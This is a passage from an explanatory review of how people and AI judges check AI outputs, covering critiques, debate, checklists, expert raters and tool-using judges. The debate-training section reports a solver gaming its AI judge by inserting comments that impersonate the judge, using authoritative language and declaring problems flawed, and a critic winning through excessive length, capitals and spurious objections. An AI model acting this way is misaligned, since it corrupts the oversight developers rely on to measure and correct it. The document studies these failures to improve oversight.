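| First | All 1,918 | None | 25.2 |
| Ten versions | The 611 with confidence of 0.75 or less | None for one group, some for nine | 14.2 |
| Extra round for majority votes | The same 611 | Search results and quotations | 14.8 |
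| Later wave | All 1,918 | None for one group, some for three | 13.0 |

Throughput was nearly halved with assistance, but assistance may not be the only cause because the rounds differ in other ways. The second and third used only sentences that the checker was less sure about, which may well take people longer too. The later wave returned to the full set, but its throughput figure averages one unassisted group with three assisted ones. Its raters were also more experienced, and may have become more accurate partly by working more slowly.

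The ten versions allow a fairer comparison because every group worked on the same sentences. Every kind of assistance increased the time per sentence, including versions that gave raters a verdict they could have accepted. Raters had more to read, and those who saw quotations may have followed the links to check them. The slowest group saw only the search results, which didn't make its ratings more accurate.

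## Do critiques, opposing arguments and checklists help raters find errors?

A rater with enough time and good sources can still miss an error by looking in the wrong place. To direct raters' attention, developers can show them a written critique of the output, have an opponent argue against it, or give them a checklist of faults to look for. Critiques have helped people find more real errors, but have also led them to report more errors that weren't there. Debates have helped most when the debaters could see evidence that the judge couldn't.

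### Critiques of misleading summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Raters had to list as many faults as they could find, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt with a click and then edit.

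Some of the summaries were written by the model, and some by people writing as well as they could. For the rest, the researchers asked people to plant a hard-to-detect flaw and record it. These writers later checked whether raters had found the planted flaw and whether the other flaws the raters reported were valid.

| Deliberately misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
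| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid faults reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Even with critiques, raters missed the planted flaw more than half the time. The critiques also made them report over 50% more faults. The share of valid faults barely changed, so the number of invalid ones must have risen too, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

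Raters with critiques reported a fault in 78% of cases when judging the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for unassisted raters, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6. The experiment had no gold labels for these summaries, so we can't tell how much of the drop in ratings was justified. Most of the extra faults were minor, and they were typically omissions. Raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, either because the critiques were good or because raters didn't examine them closely.

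Assisted raters took slightly longer, mainly because they wrote down more faults. In RLHF, though, raters usually compare two outputs rather than list faults. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a comparison task and found it harder to work with.

They also tested whether a model that can recognise a poor answer can explain what is wrong with it. Their measurements suggested that it often can't, and they found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities was smaller in larger models. A critique can therefore leave out a fault that the same model would have detected if asked a yes-or-no question.

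### CriticGPT finds more bugs and invents more

OpenAI later built a critic for computer code, using a version of GPT-4. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained this system, CriticGPT, with help from the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers:

1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT has written, and describes it as if reporting it in a code review.
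2. The contractor checks that an existing AI critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code, already knowing where the bug is.
4. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and its scores steer the critic's training.

Planting the bug gives the contractor a known error to check critiques against. Contractors agreed more about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

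For comparison, the researchers paid contractors to review code themselves. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took around 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors writing shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own rather than planted, contractors preferred a model's critique to a person's 63% of the time.

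The models also reported many more bugs that didn't exist and raised more trivial complaints. A long list of possible problems is more likely to include the real one, but it is also more likely to include a false one. To control this trade-off, the researchers had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised.

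Raising λ favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. When human reviewers edited CriticGPT's critiques, their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer invented or trivial problems, though still more than reviews by people working unaided.

McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would produce the best ratings for training. Finding out would have required collecting a separate set of ratings at each setting and training a model on each set, which was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but acknowledged that a critic could add biases of its own. For example, a critic that regularly objected to an unusual but valid way of writing code would introduce a systematic error.

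Another test used real ChatGPT training data, most of it not code. The researchers ran the critic on answers that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, they showed the answer and the critique to a person, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The critic did at least direct people to answers that they then judged worse, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had picked out, and the people reviewing them had just read an argument against them.

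### Debate when the judge can't see the evidence

A rater who reads a critique must still decide whether the critic is right. In a debate, two equally capable AI systems or people argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks one. The researchers who proposed debate in 2018 hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, making honesty the most successful strategy.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with human debaters and judges, using hard questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY collection. The debaters, many from New York University's debate team, had the whole story. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software confirmed were genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or continued for a small points penalty.

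The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions one expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. They meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where one model argues for its answer and nobody contradicts it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with AI debaters and 21 trained judges.

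| Experiment | Debaters | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with one expert | Accuracy without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% |

A human expert arguing alone for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In more than half of their mistakes with a single expert, judges had failed to get the key evidence out of someone who was hiding it. A second expert who has read the story and argues the other side can quote that evidence to the judge.

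GPT-4 was a poor debater in 2023. It gave less than half as many quotations as people did and often repeated them. It was also unconvincing when it argued for a wrong answer, so single-expert sessions looked safer than they would be with a better liar. Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters by generating 16 arguments at a time and using the most persuasive one. In tests with an AI judge, choosing more persuasive arguments made the judge more accurate in debates but less accurate when it heard only one side. This matters for training because training also selects for persuasive arguments.

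All of these debates depended on certified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell. The judges in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment did have the passage, but nobody pointed them to the part that contradicted the model.

### Debate when the judge has the same information

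Debaters are useful by design when the source is hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate without this advantage. The judges were AI models standing in for people, and most were weaker than the debaters. The nine tasks included reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and science questions.

When the judge couldn't see the passage, debate usually made it more accurate than answering alone, but every judge did best when given the passage. On tasks without a hidden text, debate gave the judge little or no advantage over answering alone. Debate did beat consultancy on these tasks, but consultancy is a weak baseline because its single expert argues for the wrong answer half the time.

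In a more realistic version, the AI chose which answer to defend. When the judge heard only from that AI, the judge tended to agree whether the AI was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the AI, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones. On tasks without a hidden text, the strongest judge's overall accuracy was about the same with or without an opponent.

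Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, identify two conditions for debate to help an AI judge. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's position as a claim to verify. A judge that only summarises what the critic wrote does not reliably benefit. Giving the critic a passage hidden from the judge is one way to create the advantage, but greater skill or knowledge could also do it.

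Evidence from human studies without a hidden text is more recent and less impressive. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged pairs of statements about little-known scientific developments, such as supersonic aircraft policy or mirror life. About half started with a wrong general belief about the topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

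Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single AI expert produced no significant change (51.3% to 48.8%). However, the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final score was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges' answers after the debate raised accuracy to 62.5% by majority vote and 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy.

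Strong prior beliefs can also limit how much debate helps. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser, but the benefit was greatest for those who already accepted the scientific consensus. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters could search the web themselves, and showing them arguments for opposite verdicts did not significantly improve their accuracy.

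### Training a critic alongside the solver

These experiments tested judges on arguments from models that hadn't trained against those judges. In training, both the model and its critic can learn what persuades a particular judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward.

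One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the solver and the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team never updated. Each round of training worked as follows:

1. The solver reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and rules on whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
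4. The solver's reward, r, is the share of rulings in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r.
5. Training adjusts the model to make high-reward solutions and critiques more likely.

If six of the eight rulings favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25, before any penalties for length or format. The team knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

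| What determined the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers, a gain of only two percentage points. The team considers what happened after accuracy peaked more important. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas with one, accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer without true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment is useful even if its best result is only slightly better.

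The judge's own reliability explains the difference. The team measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guesses:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers the judge approves and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers it approves and rejects. In the earlier invented example of 100 justifications, the unchecked raters would have an MCC of 0.21. Raters who halved their wrong approvals and kept all their right ones would score 0.48, but raters who only became stricter and halved both kinds of approval would score 0.09. During training, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic but held up for much longer with one.

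Without a critic, the solver learned crude tricks, such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The solver also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but it didn't start impersonating the judge.

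Several other ways of making the judge's task easier failed. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one, as RLHF commonly does with people, led the solver to exploit the judge even faster. Making the solver write numbered steps also gave worse results. In early trials, a fixed critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver did no better than no critic. This suggests that training a model against an off-the-shelf critic may not help, but the trials used an AI judge, so they don't show how well human raters would do with CriticGPT.

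### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic also learned tricks. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Penalizing critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but the critic still used bold type and capital letters and claimed to have found catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

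One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it got no reward for doing so. It pointed out some real gaps in the reasoning, but it also raised minor objections to the wording of problems.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic's honesty matters little, because developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver. They compare the critic to a lawyer who makes the strongest case whatever the facts. Their argument is reasonable as long as right answers still earn more than wrong ones, which is the condition in Rad and colleagues' analysis of noisy rewards. But the word limit may exclude the careful explanation of a subtle error that the judge most needs. A critic trained this way would also make a poor assistant for human raters, who would have to read its one-sided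 arguments.

The team also tried rewarding a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although the same model could learn to classify solutions as right or wrong. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap between recognising a flaw and explaining it. The judge's verdicts may also have been too inconsistent to train the critic well, or may have changed too rarely in response to critiques.

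Letting the solver reply to the critique kept a weakened judge reliable for longer and improved the solver's accuracy. The team had weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. In early trials with the standard judge, they found no benefit from the extra round.

The judge in this study ruled only on final answers, so the accuracy figures don't show how many correct answers came with sound reasoning. A solution with a correct answer was supposed to win even if its reasoning was faulty. When the critic exposed a faulty step, the judge therefore couldn't simply reject the solution, but still had to work out whether the answer was right. This makes judging harder and removes part of debate's supposed advantage, which is that checking one disputed step should be easier than solving the whole problem.

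Debate training also took longer. The team used a learning rate four times lower to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver to write better solutions.

A concurrent study by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), as described by Kenton and colleagues, also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge, but the results were less encouraging. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training. The DeepMind team points out that Wells and colleagues limited their model's reasoning to 768 tokens because it could already solve most of their easier problems. This limit may account for some of the difference between the studies. But DeepMind's own critic also overwhelmed the judge until the team limited the length of its output, so the success of debate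 training seems to depend heavily on such details.

### Lists of faults to look for

A checklist doesn't need a capable critic, and it can't adapt to fool a particular rater. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes a related method that DeepMind used for its chatbot Sparrow. DeepMind broke good behaviour down into separate rules that raters could judge one at a time. One rule barred Sparrow from making assumptions about the user that the conversation didn't support.

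In a task called adversarial probing, a rater received one rule and tried to make Sparrow break it. The rater chose a promising topic, steered an otherwise reasonable conversation towards a violation, and reported whether the attempt succeeded. Probing produces examples of faults that might rarely come up in ordinary use. It works less well for convincing errors, because a rater who doesn't recognise a violation will report that the attempt failed.

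Raters who compared Sparrow's replies also answered questions before choosing one. They marked whether the conversation called for outside knowledge, whether each reply was plausible, and whether any evidence given with a reply supported it. Like WebGPT's seven steps, these questions make it harder to choose a reply on general impression alone. But raters can still answer the questions incorrectly, and completing the checklist may make them more confident in a wrong verdict.

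A useful checklist might draw on Michael and colleagues' review of their judges' mistakes. In 38% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 25%, the judge had decided after a single round, before either debater could reply to the other. Michael and colleagues propose making judges wait at least one more round after the first and after any change of mind. This rule is easy to enforce and doesn't require the rater to know which error to expect.

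A list of specific faults is harder to get right because it may distract raters from faults it leaves out. A test of such a list therefore needs to include errors the list doesn't mention. Mang and colleagues' checklists greatly reduced miracle steps, and they avoided much of this difficulty because each was written for a single mathematics problem. However, they guided an automated grader, so their success doesn't show how much checklists would help human raters.

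## When do domain experts judge justifications better than crowdworkers?

Critiques and checklists help raters find the sentences to check, but raters who don't know the subject may still miss the error. Experts' knowledge clearly helps them recognise false technical claims. They might also notice when an answer leaves out an important study, but researchers have hardly tested this. Experts also disagree with each other more than one might expect of people trained in the same field.

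### Specialist questions with the web at hand

GPQA, a 2023 test, has 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be "Google-proof". According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with a PhD in the relevant field, or working towards one, got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, although they could search the web freely and spent over 30 minutes on average.

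Random guessing on GPQA would score 25%. Assuming people guessed at random when they didn't know an answer, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. Extra time helped Pang and colleagues' readers far more than it helped the GPQA outsiders, because the readers' answers were in a passage they could understand. A GPQA outsider might find the right page and still not know how to work out the answer from it.

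The gap between experts and outsiders is probably wider than it would be on ordinary questions, because the question writers were trying to stump people who could use a search engine. It would be wider still on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset now used as a standard test of AI models, because that subset contains only questions that both experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. GPQA also tested how well people answer questions, not how well they judge an AI's argument for an answer.

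### Specialists checking answers in their own fields

Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) came closer to a rater's task in *EXPERTQA*. They recruited 484 people with a formal education and at least three years' work experience in one of 32 fields. These specialists wrote questions from their work, then judged AI systems' answers to them. For each sentence, they marked whether the evidence supported it, whether it was true, and whether they would trust the source. They then corrected the answer. This took an average of 13.83 minutes per answer, or about 2.4 minutes per sentence.

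Asking about support, truth and the source separately avoids a weakness of GopherCite's procedure, in which a false answer could pass because a web page backed it. In medicine, about 35% of claims lacked full support, and about 51% came with a source that the specialist didn't consider fully reliable, such as a blog comment cited in an answer about breast cancer.

Expert knowledge can also keep a sound claim from being rejected. One answer advised adding baking soda or calcium carbonate to acidic water to raise its pH. The cited passage said that alkalis raise pH but didn't mention calcium carbonate. The specialist judged the claim fully supported, while an automatic checker rejected it. Malaviya and colleagues explain that people fill such gaps with background knowledge, in this case that calcium carbonate is an alkali.

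The specialists were still cautious, marking only just over half of the claims "definitely correct". Malaviya and colleagues suggest that it is hard to be more certain in a short time. Only one specialist judged each answer, so the data don't measure how often two would have agreed. But the researchers re-judged samples from medicine and engineering, their own fields, and for most kinds of label they agreed with the specialists more than 85% of the time.

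*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested specialists against known answers. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the field they judged. They proposed six research questions, received an AI-written report on each, and kept the three reports they felt most confident about checking. About a quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests. In most of these, the researchers had altered a sentence to add a realistic error, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause and effect, or a missing qualification. The specialists knew that hidden tests existed and that their full pay depended on passing them.

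The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Since 120 of the 143 claims contained a planted error, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Based on the counts, the specialists accepted between 28% and 47% of the planted errors. Checking a claim in such a report can take hours and require reading several papers, so even specialists need time and evidence.

None of these studies gave the same AI-written justifications to specialists and crowdworkers and scored both groups against known answers. The size of the experts' advantage in this task is therefore unknown, though GPQA suggests it should be large on technical questions.

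### Noticing what is missing

A specialist might know about the two larger trials that the standing-desk answer left out. But Malaviya et al. and Huang et al. both asked about sentences that appeared in an answer, so neither study measured how often specialists notice an omission.

The closest evidence comes from a simpler task. In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019) studied people who highlighted the parts of medical abstracts that described a trial's participants, treatments and outcomes. The text crowdworkers highlighted was usually correct, but they missed a lot. When a program was trained on their labels for treatments, 82% of the passages it marked were correct, but it found only 54% of the passages it should have marked. Yang and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers lacked the medical knowledge to recognise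 the rest. If people overlook relevant text in front of them, they will probably find it even harder to notice that something is missing.

### Why experts disagree

In Yang and colleagues' task, medical experts also agreed with each other more than crowdworkers did. For treatments, the average correlation between two people's labels was 0.68 among experts and 0.43 among crowdworkers. But judging a chatbot's medical advice leaves more room for opinion than this task, which had fairly clear rules.

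HealthBench, a 2025 test from OpenAI, is meant to reduce that room by having physicians write scoring criteria, each worth from −10 to +10 points. An AI grader can then apply each criterion to any number of new answers, so the developer doesn't need an expert for every rating. OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met a set of 34 criteria. In the original results, agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, used a different calculation on 60,896 individual judgements from the same project and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

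The physicians agreed on the other 77.5% of cases, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases.

The type of uncertainty in the conversation made a difference.

| What a separate group of physicians said about the conversation | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
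| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no settled answer | 13.4% |
| Context is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more often on questions with no settled medical answer than when nothing was uncertain. They disagreed about twice as often when the conversation left out information they needed. A developer can therefore add the missing details before asking for a rating, or tell raters what to assume.

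Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would help much less. Differences in strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Missing context also explains only about 3% of the disagreement. Some of the rest may be inconsistency within individuals, which can't be measured from this data because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an older study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier diagnosis in only 53% of cases.

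Experts disagree even more about ordinary chatbot conversations. The MultiPref dataset contains 10,461 comparisons between pairs of answers, each rated by two crowdworkers and two people screened as experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the comparisons, including cases where one expert chose a tie and the other preferred an answer.

Much of this disagreement has little to do with expertise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined a sample of MultiPref comparisons on which raters had split. Answer length contributed to 38% of the splits and formatting to 20%, while factual or other errors contributed to only 14%. A chemistry degree may help a rater spot a wrong reaction, but it doesn't settle whether an answer should use bullet points. Developers would get more from experts by asking them about correctness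 and leaving style to other raters.

### Disagreement that a ranking hides

Jha then looked only at the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In a second dataset, the researchers who had built a test and the experts they recruited named opposite winners on 8.5% of comparable items. But in both datasets, the six AI models ranked in the same order whichever group's labels were used.

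Experts' and crowdworkers' rankings of the models match because a ranking uses only averages. Suppose crowdworkers wrongly prefer ten smooth but incorrect answers from each of two models. These mistakes cancel out when the two models are ranked. But a reward model learns from each comparison, so all 20 labels train it to reward smooth but incorrect answers.

Jha didn't train a reward model, so the harm to training remains a conjecture. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models score one answer clearly above another even where people are divided. They trained one on combined ratings from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several crowdworkers scored each answer from 1 to 5. The average gap between the reward model's scores for two answers was 1.57 points where raters agreed, and 1.34 points where some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. A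 model trained with this reward model would therefore get almost as much reward for a disputed answer as for one that everybody liked. Keeping each rater's label helps because developers can then train a reward model to predict a spread of opinions instead of a single score.

The matching rankings were also partly luck. Jha estimates that switching from experts to crowdworkers would change the order of six models 28% of the time. With ten models in the same range of quality, the chance rises to 86%.

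Developers often validate AI judges by how well they agree with people. All three judges in Jha's study agreed more with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A judge can therefore score higher or lower depending on whether the developer hired crowdworkers or experts. MultiPref has no gold labels, so the gap doesn't show that the judges or the crowdworkers were wrong.

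### Finding people who are really experts

Recruitment sites let people declare their own expertise, but those declarations may mean very little. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had people decide whether "they" was singular or plural in a text. Crowdworkers who said they were experts in English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. Local students with relevant training scored 80.8%. The study suggests that the site's question hadn't made clear that "expertise" meant linguistics.

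Testing people on questions with known answers is a better way to select raters than checking their credentials, as Uesato and colleagues' screening of mathematics raters showed. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that even a publication record can't replace such a test.

### How many experts to ask

When two experts disagree, a vote can't settle it. In the HealthBench data, 94% of cases had exactly two raters, so most disagreements had no majority. A third expert breaks the tie. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time.

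Experts who trained on the same ideas often make similar mistakes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports an extreme case. Fifteen website design experts predicted which of two versions of a page had done better in a live test. They agreed with each other fairly well but were right only 48.5% of the time, no better than chance. Their majority vote was right on 24 of 50 tests.

A standard formula shows why the extra experts added so little. If n experts' judgements have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

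n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. The correlation was 0.54, so the 15 were equivalent to about 1.8. Three experts would have been equivalent to 1.4, and even an unlimited number to less than 1.9. Predicting the behaviour of web users is a field full of folklore, and experts checking a physics derivation should do much better. But wherever experts might share a false belief, a panel should include people with different training or, better, evidence that none of them produced.

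### Letting experts discuss their verdicts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested discussion on a task with no answer key. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by an AI, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They first worked alone, taking 90 minutes for 15 proposals, then discussed those proposals in pairs for an hour and revised their scores. The study measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same research question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

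| Preferences counted | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those held with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Discussion didn't increase agreement overall. It seems to have helped only when combined with a confidence filter, which discarded more than 80% of the revised preferences and left 65. Averaging the two partners' scores without discussion gave 57% agreement. Requiring a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale raised agreement to 83%, but only 19 preferences qualified.

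The recorded discussions help explain why the gains were limited. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A partner can correct both problems. But 23% came from different expectations about facts nobody yet knew, such as how well a technique would work on new problems, and 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. Discussion may clarify these disagreements without resolving them.

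For their final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with a confident expert preference and a clear gap in scores, including pairs that addressed different questions. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these preferences. The best AI model agreed with 60%. Both figures measure only agreement with experts, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

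### Making experts weigh a challenge

An expert can also act as an adjudicator, who decides between competing arguments. Huang and colleagues used this approach to improve on their specialists' 60.8%:

1. The specialist judges each claim alone and gives reasons.
2. An AI checker investigates the same claims. If it reaches a different verdict, it presents its evidence.
3. The specialist compares the two arguments and changes the verdict only if the checker's is stronger.
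4. A stronger checker challenges the revised verdicts in the next round.

Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after one round, 85.3% after two and 90.9% after three. The number of claims that needed attention fell from 621 to 182, so the three rounds together increased expert time by only about half over the original checking.

The specialists used the advice selectively. In the first round, they corrected 32 of their 40 mistakes when the checker was right, and kept 19 of their 23 correct verdicts when it was wrong. Si and colleagues' crowdworkers were much easier to mislead. Expertise may explain the difference, but so may the order of the steps. The specialists, like some of Swaroop and colleagues' participants, gave their own verdict before seeing the AI's.

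The specialist and the first checker were both wrong on another 16 claims, and none of those changed because the procedure reopens a claim only when there is a dispute. The study had no group of specialists who rechecked their work without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

### Sending experts only the difficult items

Experts are scarce and usually cost more, so developers may want to use them only where crowdworkers are likely to fail. Yang and colleagues tested this approach on their medical abstracts. They trained a program to predict how difficult each sentence would be for crowdworkers, then hired medical experts to relabel the treatments in the 1,000 abstracts with the most difficult sentences and in 1,000 chosen at random. Relabelling the 2,000 abstracts cost $3,000. The table shows how well a program learned to find treatments from each mixture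 of labels. The F1 score combines the share of passages marked by the program that were correct with the share of all correct passages that it found.

| Who labelled the roughly 5,000 training abstracts | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers only | 65.3 |
| Experts for 1,000 random abstracts, crowdworkers for the rest | 68.3 |
| Experts for the 1,000 most difficult, crowdworkers for the rest | 70.3 |

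When experts handled only the 600 most difficult abstracts, the score was 68.1, almost the same as when they handled 1,000 random ones. Choosing abstracts by difficulty therefore saved about 40% of the expert work.

Yang and colleagues found that disagreement between crowdworkers was a poor sign of difficulty, with a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34 with their measure of difficulty. A convincing justification can lead all the crowdworkers to the same mistake, so if a developer sent experts only the disputed items, the experts might never see the most persuasive errors.

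The apparent gap in quality between two answers may be no better a guide. In MultiPref, the expert and crowd majorities disagreed about as often when the two AI models were far apart in overall quality (51.4%) as when they were closely matched (48.1%). Yang and colleagues' program did better by learning from the text, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.62 with measured difficulty. Experts would therefore also need to see some items that every crowdworker found easy.

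## Can AI judges do the checking?

Experts are too scarce to check every justification, so developers want AI judges to do most of the checking. AI judges check best when they can run code or compare an answer with a trusted reference. They do much worse when they must rely on their training. Two judges with similar overall scores can also make opposite kinds of mistakes.

### How an AI judge checks a justification

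Like Jain and colleagues' checker, most systems split a justification into claims and judge each one against evidence. Some open the cited source or run code instead of searching the web. A program then combines the verdicts into a score.

*Dr.Credit* (2026), which describes a way to train AI research agents, includes the instructions for its citation judge. The judge must divide each claim into its factual parts and check every part against the supplied sources, without using outside knowledge. In one example, the claim is that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million, but the source mentions only the launch. The judge must also disregard how authoritative a source is. A judge that follows these instructions will, like GopherCite's raters, approve a false claim if it appears on the cited page.

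### Adding search, code and arithmetic

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built a judge that compares two answers using three tools. One looks up facts on the web, another runs code, and the third uses code to check mathematics. A language model first selects the tools that suit each answer. The system then runs those tools and gives their results to the model, which picks the better answer. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary AI judge instead.

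The table shows how often judges that used GPT-4o picked the right answer. Guessing would score 50%. The detailed prompt told the judge, among other things, to write its own answer first.

| Task | Prompt for the ordinary judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Simple | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | Detailed | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | Detailed | 38% | 72% |
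| RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems | Simple | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH | Detailed | 88% | 93% |

For the factual task, the researchers planted one to three errors in one of the two answers, so they knew which was better. Three human annotators chose the better answer 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie. The judge did slightly better than the annotators with the tools, but it had already outperformed them with the detailed prompt alone.

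The tools made the biggest difference in programming. Without them, judges did worse than chance because they tended to prefer faulty code written by GPT-4 to a working solution. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the judges favoured text that resembled their own. Running the code gave the judges evidence that didn't depend on style.

Results were worse on 116 primary-school word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve. Judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and the detailed prompt without tools did better. On simple programming tasks, where the best judges already scored above 97%, tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points. The researchers think the code-running step may have introduced errors.

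Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 of the system's mistakes on general chat and safety questions and found that it had chosen a tool poorly in nine. With some dangerous requests, for example, it checked the facts in both responses and picked the more accurate one when it should have picked the refusal.

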